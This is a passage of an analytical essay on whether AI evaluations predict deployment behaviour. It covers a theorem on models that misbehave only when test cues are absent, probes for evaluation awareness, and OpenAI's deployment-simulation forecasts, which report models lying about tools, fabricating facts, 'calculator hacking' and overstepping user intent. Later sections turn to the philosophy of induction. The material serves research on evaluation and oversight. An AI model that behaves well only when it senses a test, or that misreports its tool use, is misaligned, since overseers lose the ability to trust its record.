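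- Two of the possible policies agree in every conversation that the test could produce, and differ in some others.

The conclusion is that no test of behaviour alone can tell these two policies apart. To see why, let $o_i$ be the evaluator's $i$-th message and $h_{i-1}$ the conversation before it. The probability of a given test record is

$$P(\text{record}) = \int P(z \mid \text{test}) \prod_i P(o_i \mid h_{i-1})\, \pi(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, o_i, z)\, dz.$$

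The policy affects only the last factor in the expression. If two policies agree on every conversation and every cue that occurs in the test, each possible record has the same probability under both, so repeating the test does not help tell them apart.

The argument depends on the premise that two policies agree throughout the test and differ elsewhere. Once we grant it, the rest follows easily, and the proof would also work for an X-ray reader that fails only on images from portable scanners. Evaluation awareness makes the premise harder to dismiss. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, and an evaluator tests it on 10,000 tasks drawn at random from the same distribution, cues included. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. But if the model misbehaves only when a certain cue is absent, and every test contains the cue, the chance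 is 100%, even though the requests themselves can be perfectly representative.

The theorem does not imply that any actual model has such a policy, or that behavioural tests are useless. Suppose that before the test an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is always safe, a 15% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 5% chance that it misbehaves only outside tests. If the test would certainly expose open misbehaviour, a clean result raises the chance that the model is always safe to about 94%, and the chance that it misbehaves only outside tests to about 6%. The test leaves the odds between these two possibilities at 16 to 1. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a limit on what a clean record can establish, not as a case against testing.

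### Less recognisable tests and evidence from inside the model

One remedy is to remove the cues. If deployment-like cues also occur in the test, two policies that differ when those cues are present no longer satisfy the third premise. Santos-Grueiro gives a bound for the intermediate case. Let $V$ be the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in tests and in deployment, and let $I$ be the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which is zero if the cues reveal nothing. Then

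$$V \le \sqrt{2I}.$$

If tests and real cases are equally common, $I$ is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Even when $I$ is 0.005, under 1% of that maximum, the bound allows the rate of a behaviour to differ by ten percentage points between tests and real use. This corresponds to a detector that tells the two apart correctly 55% of the time. The rate is guaranteed to differ by no more than one case in a thousand only if the best possible detector is right at most 50.05% of the time, and distinguishing that accuracy from chance would take millions of transcripts. Reducing the cues is worthwhile, but an evaluator can hardly verify that they are weak enough to rule out rare misbehaviour.

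Long tasks make this harder. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), Santos-Grueiro notes that weak cues may add up. If a model could guess correctly 55% of the time from each message alone, and the messages were independent, a majority vote over 400 such guesses would be right about 98% of the time.

Some cues may be easy to remove. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was, and that it disappeared when researchers removed instructions telling the model to reflect on its own thinking.

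The other remedy is to use evidence from the model's internal activity, which could distinguish policies that produce identical test records because the theorem covers only evidence from behaviour. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that researchers fit to separate tests from real use. Heidari and colleagues found such a signal in all six open models they examined, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test did not state any awareness of being tested, and the probe barely predicted which responses did.

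A probe can also detect the wrong thing. Benchmark prompts tend to be more tidily formatted than real users' prompts, so a probe trained to tell them apart may only recognise formatting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated format from purpose and found that probes responded overwhelmingly to format.

Researchers can also *steer* the model by adding to or subtracting from its internal activity along the probe's direction as it runs. If they could remove the model's recognition of the test and nothing else, they would see how it behaves when a test looks like real use to it, which no ordinary test can show. But they can't be sure that they have removed all of the recognition, and strong steering can damage the model. In the experiments by Heidari and colleagues, one model returned empty responses at some settings.

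Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a habit that holds only under test conditions. An evaluator who relies on a probe also has to make a no-shift assumption, that the probe works in deployment as it did on the transcripts used to check it.

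## Can a test be built from deployment data before release?

When a company invents tasks to test whether its assistant deletes protected files, the assistant may recognise them as tests. If people already use an older version of the assistant, the company can instead give their requests to the new version and see how it responds. Williams and colleagues tried this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. The researchers also checked whether misbehaviour rates in the simulation matched those after release.

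### Replaying old conversations

Suppose model $Y$ is in use and model $X$ is the candidate to replace it. The developer picks user messages at random from $Y$'s recent conversations. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and has $X$ write the next reply. Another model, the *grader*, judges whether the reply contains a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast, written $r(X \to Y)$. The developer fixes the forecast and the grader's instructions before the release, then runs the same grader on $X$'s real conversations afterwards to find the actual rate, $r(X)$.

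Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

OpenAI's sample excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates after release came from traffic with the same exclusions, so a close match between the forecasts and those rates wouldn't show that the forecasts hold for excluded uses, such as a law firm uploading contracts.

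A random sample can also contain misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for. In what is now called *calculator hacking*, GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have caught this before release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the result is weak evidence about how often such an audit would miss one.

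### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and the old model's record already shows which ones. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the simple guess that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

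A developer may mainly want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's system cards already report scores for nine of the 20 categories on difficult prompts, which are real user requests that led earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, the actual rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation gave the right direction for 12 of the 13 changes (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation gave the right direction for 84% of changes of at least this size.

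Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model ever failed on those prompts, so the scores could not show a change in either direction, but the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A large enough random sample of conversations avoids this problem. However, there are only 13 changes, and they come from the same few categories.

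The simulation did worse against the guess that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation would be more accurate than this guess on average over the 20 categories, but the data did not support this ($p = 0.66$). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
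|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong. The test of average accuracy scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the count that Williams and colleagues later observed, which gives common misbehaviours the most weight. The simulation's score gained a lot from its forecast for lying about tools but lost slightly more from its forecast for fabricated facts.

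Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But using the old rate amounts to guessing no change, which is bound to do badly in categories that changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be. A developer can only see in advance where the simulation forecasts a large change. Going by the published rates, eight forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast was closer to the outcome in four of these categories, and the old rate was closer in the other four.

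Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. Those forecasts did not clearly beat either the old rates ($p = 0.64$) or estimates based on the difficult prompts ($p = 0.13$). After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, but they came too late to inform the release. They beat the estimates based on the difficult prompts with $p = 0.006$. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected an error in those estimates, which improved them and weakened the result to $p = 0.047$. Williams and colleagues say that the corrected result is not confirmatory.

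### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. It can also fail because the test environment differs from the real one, for instance if web searches return different results in the simulation. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then ran the simulation again on GPT-5.4's own conversations. The total error is the product of two ratios:

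$$\frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)} \;=\; \frac{r(5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}.$$

The ratio $r(5.4)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ compares GPT-5.4's behaviour outside and inside the simulation on the same kind of conversations, so it measures the error from the environment. The ratio $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ compares new conversations with old ones inside the simulation, so it measures the error from the change in conversations.

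The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the change in conversations can explain a factor of at most 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the production system, which they have since fixed.

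The two errors can also cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck. So unless the developer has looked at both ratios, a good forecast for one release is weaker evidence about the next than it seems.

A developer can check the simulated environment before release by running the old model on its own conversations. GPT-5.2's actual rate of harassing replies was 56.0 per 100,000, but its simulated rate was only 37.6, so the developer could have seen before releasing GPT-5.4 that the simulation understated harassment by about a third. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the actual rate was 110. The correction assumes that the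 simulation distorts both models' behaviour equally, which may not be true if, say, the new model searches the web far more often.

The developer cannot check the change in conversations this way before release, because $r(X \to X)$ requires conversations that people have had with $X$. The developer can look at how much conversations changed at earlier releases, but four deployments include only three changes of model. Even if the next change is exchangeable with those three, there could be a 1 in 4 chance that it will be the largest of the four.

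People's use of a model also changes while the model stays the same. For the median category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of conversation, but concluded that using only the most recent weeks might have been better. Similarly, the latest scores were often the best guide in the forecasts from dated benchmarks.

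Neither ratio reveals the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of all lies before and after release, the forecast will match the outcome and both will be half the true rate. The graders detect many kinds of dishonesty from the model's chain of thought, so they would miss more if later models wrote down less of their reasoning.

### Simulating the tools

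The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model acts on other systems. A coding assistant may run hundreds of commands in one task, and the files it worked on last month have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also be risky, since it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model as a *tool simulator*. When the model being tested issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have returned.

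The tool simulator could read the original conversation, so that a repeated command got its original result. It could also run commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up how the real tools had responded in other conversations, and use read-only access to network services.

One test of simulated deployment used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to chance. As with any two-sample test, this shows only that one judge couldn't find a difference. In a more direct check on GPT-5.4's own coding tasks, the model's simulated and actual rates of misbehaviour were similar.

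OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge picked Astra's simulated work as real 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was slightly less convincing than before. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% when a mixture of models originally did the work. Using real tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that a new model will treat them as real. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

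The comparison between Astra and Sol is probably more reliable than either rate alone, since both models faced the same tasks and simulated tools. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users, so the result is mainly evidence about Astra's use inside the company.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that many of the observations of GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping what users intended came from deployment simulation. But readers can't rerun the simulation or measure the outcomes themselves, because only the developer has the conversations. Readers also need to know exactly what a forecast describes. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecasts the rates of bad replies for the model alone, and expects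 lower rates in production because other safeguards catch some of them.

Public conversations might substitute for private ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examine WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of how often each model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance.

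It is surprising that such old conversations work even this well, because about two thirds of those that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. They found that the estimates were much worse for six categories, such as false claims to have finished the work, that mostly concern tools and longer tasks. People gave models few such tasks in 2023.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. The error increased most for replies that conceal uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled.

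WildChat also makes it possible to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been ranked by Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. GPT-5.4 is also an OpenAI model that was judging OpenAI's competitors, although replacing it with a different OpenAI model barely changed the ranking.

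The evidence that WildChat predicts real misbehaviour comes only from OpenAI's models, because checking the predictions requires private traffic. WildChat's conversations also came from ChatGPT users, so the dataset may work less well for other companies' models. As of October 2026, no team outside OpenAI appears to have published a replication of the forecasts themselves. Another large developer could attempt one with its own traffic, and Williams and colleagues encourage developers to test how well public data predict their own models' behaviour.

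### Harms too rare to sample

Deployment simulation can only measure misbehaviour that occurs in the sample. Suppose that a developer simulates $n$ conversations and finds no case of some serious harm. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. Rates for which this chance is below 5% are implausible, so the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is where $e^{-np} = 0.05$:

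$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a simulation of a million conversations contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 per million. Williams and colleagues mention the possibility of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The simulation would have less than a 10% chance of containing even one such failure. If people then had a billion conversations with the model, there would be about 100 of these failures, but a simulation with no failures would be compatible with as many as 3,000. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million simulated conversations without a failure. OpenAI says that in its own experiments, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

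The developer can do better by sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose the harm can occur only in conversations about laboratory work, which make up 1% of all conversations. A true rate of 1 in 10 million overall is then 1 in 100,000 among these conversations. A million of them would contain about ten cases, and finding none would put the upper limit on the overall rate at 3 per 100 million. This method requires knowing where the harm can occur. If it can also occur in conversations about cooking, which the developer left out, the sample provides no limit on those cases.

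Williams and colleagues recommend using deployment simulation alongside adversarial tests, which search directly for requests that make a model fail. Finding one shows that the failure is possible, but not how often users will cause it.

### The next users and the last ones

Anyone who writes test tasks by hand has to assume that the tasks resemble real use in subject, wording, difficulty and everything else that affects the model. Deployment simulation requires a narrower assumption, that the next model's traffic will resemble the last model's.

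Suppose a case consists of a conversation $x$ and the grader's verdict $y$ on the reply. The same model writes the replies before and after release, and the same grader judges them, so if the test environment is faithful, the probability of a bad reply to a given conversation stays the same. Only the distribution of conversations can then change. This is covariate shift, and a developer can look for it in unlabelled inputs soon after release.

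The remaining shift can be large. Suppose 1% of conversations with the old assistant give it access to the user's files, and the new assistant deletes a protected file in 1% of such conversations. The forecast is a deletion in 0.01% of all conversations. If the new assistant is so much better that people give it access in 20% of conversations, the actual rate will be 0.2%, which is 20 times the forecast. The simulation measured the assistant's behaviour correctly, but the old traffic did not reflect how much people would trust the new assistant. Once the developer notices the new share of conversations with file access, it can reweight the simulated results and get the right rate without grading any new replies.

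The simulation also replaces only one reply at a time. The earlier turns come from a user's conversation with the old model, and the user might have written something different in response to the new one. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and covered models that people used in broadly similar ways.

Reweighting fails if the old traffic contains no conversations of the relevant kind. If the new assistant can make payments and the old one could not, the developer has no record of users asking the assistant to make a payment and will have to write those tests by hand.

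## Is the i.i.d. assumption a hypothesis or a presupposition?

Even a developer who replays real conversations has to assume that future users will resemble past ones. Any evaluation used to predict deployment depends on a similar assumption. Many writers call it the i.i.d. assumption, meaning both that the test items are independent draws and that deployment cases come from the same distribution. They don't all agree on what kind of claim it is.

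The i.i.d. assumption might be a *hypothesis* about the world, which evidence can support or refute. It might be a *presupposition* of the score, a claim that must be true for the score to mean what people take it to mean, so the score cannot support it. Or it might be a *modelling choice*, like drawing a street map as if the Earth were flat. The mapmaker knows that the Earth is round, but the choice is good if the map gets people to the right street.

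Langford treats the i.i.d. assumption as something close to a presupposition. His blog post *Watchword* distinguishes three uses of "assumption" in machine learning: a preference for some solutions over others, the "if" part of a theorem, and an axiom, which people take to be true but cannot verify. He prefers the last use and gives the i.i.d. assumption as an example. In another post, *Which Assumptions are Reasonable?*, he still rates it "sometimes" reasonable, finding it plausible for a physics data set from a 2004 competition but unreasonable for stock markets and wars.

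A reader of that post asked how anyone can call an assumption reasonable without a way to check it. Someone replied by offering to produce, for any test the reader named, a data source that violates the assumption but still passes with high probability. This is much the same point as Freedman's theorems, and it has the same limit, since being able to build such a source does not show that a hospital is one.

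### Presuppositions of sentences and of scores

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made presupposition a standard topic in the study of language. Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, defines Strawson's notion as a relation between two statements in which, if the presupposed statement is false, the other is neither true nor false. For example, "Kepler died in misery" presupposes that Kepler existed. An encyclopedia article, also called *Presupposition*, describes the best-known case, "The present king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell held that this sentence asserts that France has a king and is therefore false. Strawson held that if there is no king, the question of whether the sentence is true or false "does not arise".

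The prediction "The model will be right on 90% of next year's X-rays" will turn out true or false whether or not the distribution shifts, so the no-shift assumption is not a presupposition of this kind for it. The prediction could even turn out true by luck after a shift. The assumption is needed to infer the prediction from the score, and if it is false, the score no longer justifies the prediction.

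The phrase "the model's true error rate" is closer to Strawson's examples, because it presupposes a single distribution. If the patients differ from month to month, the phrase may not refer to any single rate. A claim about the true error rate can still be informative even then. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* discusses why "The king of France is behind that door" strikes people as simply false. On the account it largely accepts, the sentence contains an untruth besides the presupposition that France has a king, since nobody of that description is behind the door. Similarly, if a model errs on between 20% and 30% of cases every month, "Its true error rate is 10%" is a bad description of any month.

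### The circularity argument

The case for calling the no-shift assumption a presupposition of the score rests on a short argument:

1. A held-out score is evidence about deployment only if the no-shift assumption holds.
2. An evaluator who uses the score as evidence about deployment therefore already accepts the no-shift assumption.
3. Evidence cannot support an assumption that one must accept in order to use it.
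4. The score therefore cannot support the no-shift assumption.

Step 1 is too strong. *Watchword* warns against inferring that an algorithm designed for i.i.d. data will fail whenever the data are not i.i.d. We can conclude only that it *may* fail. In the portable-scanner example, where only a tenth of deployment cases are of a new kind, a score of 90% still implies an accuracy of at least 81%. Inferring deployment accuracy from the score requires some assumption that links test cases to deployment, but it can be much weaker than assuming no shift.

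With that correction, step 2 is nearly right, except that an evaluator can adopt an assumption provisionally to see what follows from it. If the score and the no-shift assumption together imply an accuracy of about 90% in deployment, and the hospital then measures 85% on enough cases to rule out chance, the evaluator has used the score to help refute the assumption needed to interpret it, and should give that assumption up.

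Step 3 is false as a general principle. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 75% chance that the no-shift assumption holds and a 25% chance that somebody left the difficult images out of the test set. Real X-rays are hard to read, so the evaluator gives a score above 99% a probability of 2% if there is no shift and 30% if somebody removed the difficult images. By Bayes's rule, a score above 99% would lower the probability of no shift from 75% to about 17%. A lower score must then raise it, in this case to about 81%.

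This support comes from combining the score with knowledge of how hard the X-rays in deployment are. Without that knowledge, the score is equally probable whether or not there is a shift. Step 4 is therefore correct about the score alone, but not because of any principle about circular evidence.

A claim can be a presupposition of one measurement and a hypothesis tested by another. When you weigh yourself on a bathroom scale, you presuppose that it shows zero when empty. The reading isn't evidence that it does, but you can step off and check. Similarly, an evaluator who computes a held-out score presupposes that there is no shift between test and deployment, and someone who later counts the model's errors in deployment can test that assumption.

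Before deployment, the assumption can also be supported by evidence such as a record of how the data were sampled and the tests for particular departures from it that Mayo and Spanos defend. If the model's accuracy has carried over to ten other hospitals, that is some reason to expect it to carry over to an eleventh.

### Past transfers and Hume's problem

The inference from ten hospitals to the eleventh assumes that past transfers are a guide to future ones. Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, distinguishes *relations of ideas*, which thought alone can establish, from *matters of fact*. One of his examples of a relation of ideas is that three times five equals half of thirty. Hoeffding's inequality is also a relation of ideas, because its proof requires no observations, but the no-shift assumption is a matter of fact.

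Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe Hume's argument as a fork. We can't show by pure reasoning that past patterns will continue, because we can suppose without contradiction that they stop. We also can't show it from experience, because an argument from experience already assumes that past patterns are a guide to new cases. A developer who says "Our scores have always carried over, so this one will too" is making the second kind of argument.

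In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky apply this to the step from a test score to deployment, which they describe as a human inference that the model will be used in places like the one where it was tested. They argue that statistical learning theory can't justify this inference without circularity, because the theory assumes i.i.d. or exchangeable data. The calculation for the eleventh hospital is circular in this way because it assumes that the eleven hospitals are exchangeable. A developer could test that assumption on earlier groups of hospitals, but would then have to assume that the groups are exchangeable.

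The difficulty is worst where nobody can obtain the right answers. Spelda and Stritecky give the examples of reconstructing images of distant objects from sparse radio-telescope data and reconstructing ancient climates from ice cores and tree rings. Researchers train such models on synthetic data or on data from here and now, and can't check the results.

Past results also leave open which pattern will continue. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) credits the philosopher Nelson Goodman with the point that past experience does not settle in what respects the future will resemble it. If the first ten hospitals all treated adults, their results fit both "The reader works in hospitals" and "The reader works on adults". They give different predictions for a children's hospital, and the ten results do not favour either one. A procedure for choosing the right pattern would not solve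 the problem, because the procedure would also need a justification.

In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti distinguishes the choices that narrow down the possible patterns, such as the algorithm and its settings, from the basic assumption that the world will not change drastically. A developer can improve these choices for years without getting any evidence for that assumption.

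Hume's argument also applies to the expectation that bread will be nourishing tomorrow, so it gives no particular reason to distrust models that read X-rays. Nor does it make all assumptions about deployment equally doubtful in practice. By any everyday standard, somebody who has checked an assumption at ten hospitals has better grounds for it than somebody who has checked it at none. But Hume's argument does rule out a proof that this standard will keep working.

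### The no-free-lunch theorems

A group of mathematical results, known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*, can look like a proof that no learning method deserves more trust than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the idea with oatmeal. Somebody eats a bowl of it on each of three days, and predicts every morning from the earlier days alone whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method, however sensible or silly, does equally well overall:

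| Wrong predictions | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half of the time on average.

David Wolpert proved similar results for classification in the 1990s. He counted only errors on inputs outside the training set, to exclude a method's ability to reproduce what it has already seen (*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, 2020). If every way of labelling the unseen inputs is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of 50% on them. This includes *cross-validation*, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, and *anti-cross-validation*, which picks the one that does worst. In *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, Wolpert concludes that anyone who relies on a method because it fits the training data is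 implicitly making "an assumption about the physical universe".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert gives no good reason to treat all labellings as equally likely. Treating them that way amounts to assuming that the label of every new input is an independent coin toss, which makes learning impossible from the start. Wolpert answers such criticism by saying that users must justify their own, different assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since he claims that all algorithms are equivalent.

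A held-out score is relevant to this dispute. If the labels of 10,000 unseen X-rays were coin tosses, any model would score about 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A score of 90% is 80 standard deviations higher. Someone already certain that the labels were coin tosses would call this a fluke and still expect 50% on the next image, but anyone else would conclude that the labels follow a pattern and that the model has learned much of it. The score supports this conclusion only for images like those in the test set, because a pattern that ended on the day of release would have produced the same score.

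A weaker result holds without the equal weights. Any algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. Every such algorithm must therefore favour some patterns over others, and none is best in every situation.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that many standard learning methods have two inputs, the data and a *model*, by which they mean a set of candidate classifiers or probability distributions that the user chooses in advance. The user's assumptions about the problem go into that choice, and the method needs no built-in assumption about which patterns the world contains.

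Their main example is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the training data. If there are $|F|$ candidates and $n$ training examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, picking the candidate with the fewest training errors gives an error rate within 1.9 percentage points of the best candidate's, while picking the one with the most training errors gives a rate within 1.9 points of the worst candidate's. Both results hold for every distribution of cases, so there is a good reason to prefer the first method to the second, whether or not any of the candidates are good.

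They connect this with the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it does not follow that they all require the same one, such as the uniformity of nature, just as everybody having a mother does not mean that one woman is everybody's mother. On this *local* view, a user of a learning method has to defend only the assumptions made for the problem at hand.

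This is a convincing reply to the claim that all learning methods are equally unjustified. For deployment, it shows only that if future cases come from the distribution that produced the training data, the chosen classifier will be nearly as good on them as the best candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this guarantee relies on i.i.d. sampling, and that the assumption can be weakened to stationarity but not much further. A user can choose a different set of candidates for each problem, but has no control over which patients come later. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also accept that a complete justification of the conclusions would have to cover these assumptions, and that this leads back to the original problem of induction.

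The local view still makes the evaluator's task more manageable. The hospital only has to show that next year's X-rays will be enough like last year's for the decision at hand, not that nature is uniform. It can ask whether anyone plans to buy new scanners, open a ward or change which patients doctors refer. The answers rest on further assumptions, for instance that the purchasing department will keep to its plan, and those rest on others in turn. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that this regress soon leads outside machine learning, since the purchasing plan did not come from a learning algorithm. Samir Okasha, another philosopher they discuss, finds a regress of small assumptions less troubling than one large assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, but in practice the local view seems to be an improvement, because people in the hospital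 can check many of the small assumptions.

### Meta-induction

Spelda and Stritecky favour a different reply to Hume, from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Schurz accepts that nobody can prove induction reliable without circularity, but he defends *meta-induction*, a way of choosing among prediction methods that does nearly as well in the long run as the best method available, whatever the world is like.

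Suppose there are $m$ methods, and each gets a success score between 0 and 1 in every round. After $n$ rounds, let $S_i$ be the total score of method $i$. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the methods' next predictions, in which method $i$ has the weight

$$w_i = e^{\eta S_i}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln m}{n+1}}.$$

Three methods of forecasting the X-ray reader's accuracy might be to average all earlier periods, to use the latest period, and to continue the trend. If their total scores after 50 rounds are 40, 45 and 35, their shares of the weight are about 11%, 88% and 1%. For suitable measures of success, the meta-inductivist's success rate is never further below that of the best method than

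$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With three methods, the guarantee's bound is 26 percentage points after 50 rounds and 1.9 points after 10,000. At one forecast a month, 50 rounds take more than four years, so the guarantee is weak over any period a hospital would care about.

The bound does not assume that the rounds are i.i.d. or that the future resembles the past. Guarantees in statistics usually depend on assumptions about the data, but a commenter on the blog post *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019) points out that a clustering algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 1.5 of the best possible one, perhaps without any assumption beyond the definition of the problem. The respondent accepts this but says that guarantees about the accuracy of predictions typically depend on a particular model. Schurz's guarantee is like the clustering one because it compares a method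 with its rivals without establishing how accurate any of them will be. If all three forecasts are off by 20 points every month, the meta-inductivist's may be too.

Meta-induction also needs a record of past successes, which has to come from deployment. Before the first deployment, every method has a score of zero and therefore the same weight. Spelda and Stritecky recognise this dependence. They want developers to publish their successes and failures, and warn that late results can increase losses in the short run. Meta-induction is therefore an answer for somebody who forecasts repeatedly and learns the outcomes, but it cannot justify treating one held-out score as the error rate in deployment.

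Meta-induction also doesn't favour the no-shift assumption in particular. In the dated benchmarks of Thomas and colleagues, the latest score was usually a more accurate forecast than the average of all earlier scores. Given that record, a meta-inductivist would give little weight to a forecaster who assumes that periods differ only by chance.

### Doing without a true distribution

So far we have treated the test and deployment distributions as real things that either match or don't. Höltgen and Williamson deny that such true distributions exist. They accept that the idea is useful for dice and roulette wheels, whose odds hardly change however much we learn about them, but they think it often misleads people about human behaviour.

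Suppose a bank's records cover millions of borrowers, but only three combine a very high income with certain other favourable features, and two of those three defaulted. If the records define the true distribution, the probability of default for such people is two thirds. No sensible bank would refuse the next such applicant on that basis, and one more borrower would change the figure a lot. The figure also depends on whether someone chooses to include ten years of records or twenty. A learning method is useful because it finds general patterns, so copying this distribution exactly would defeat its purpose.

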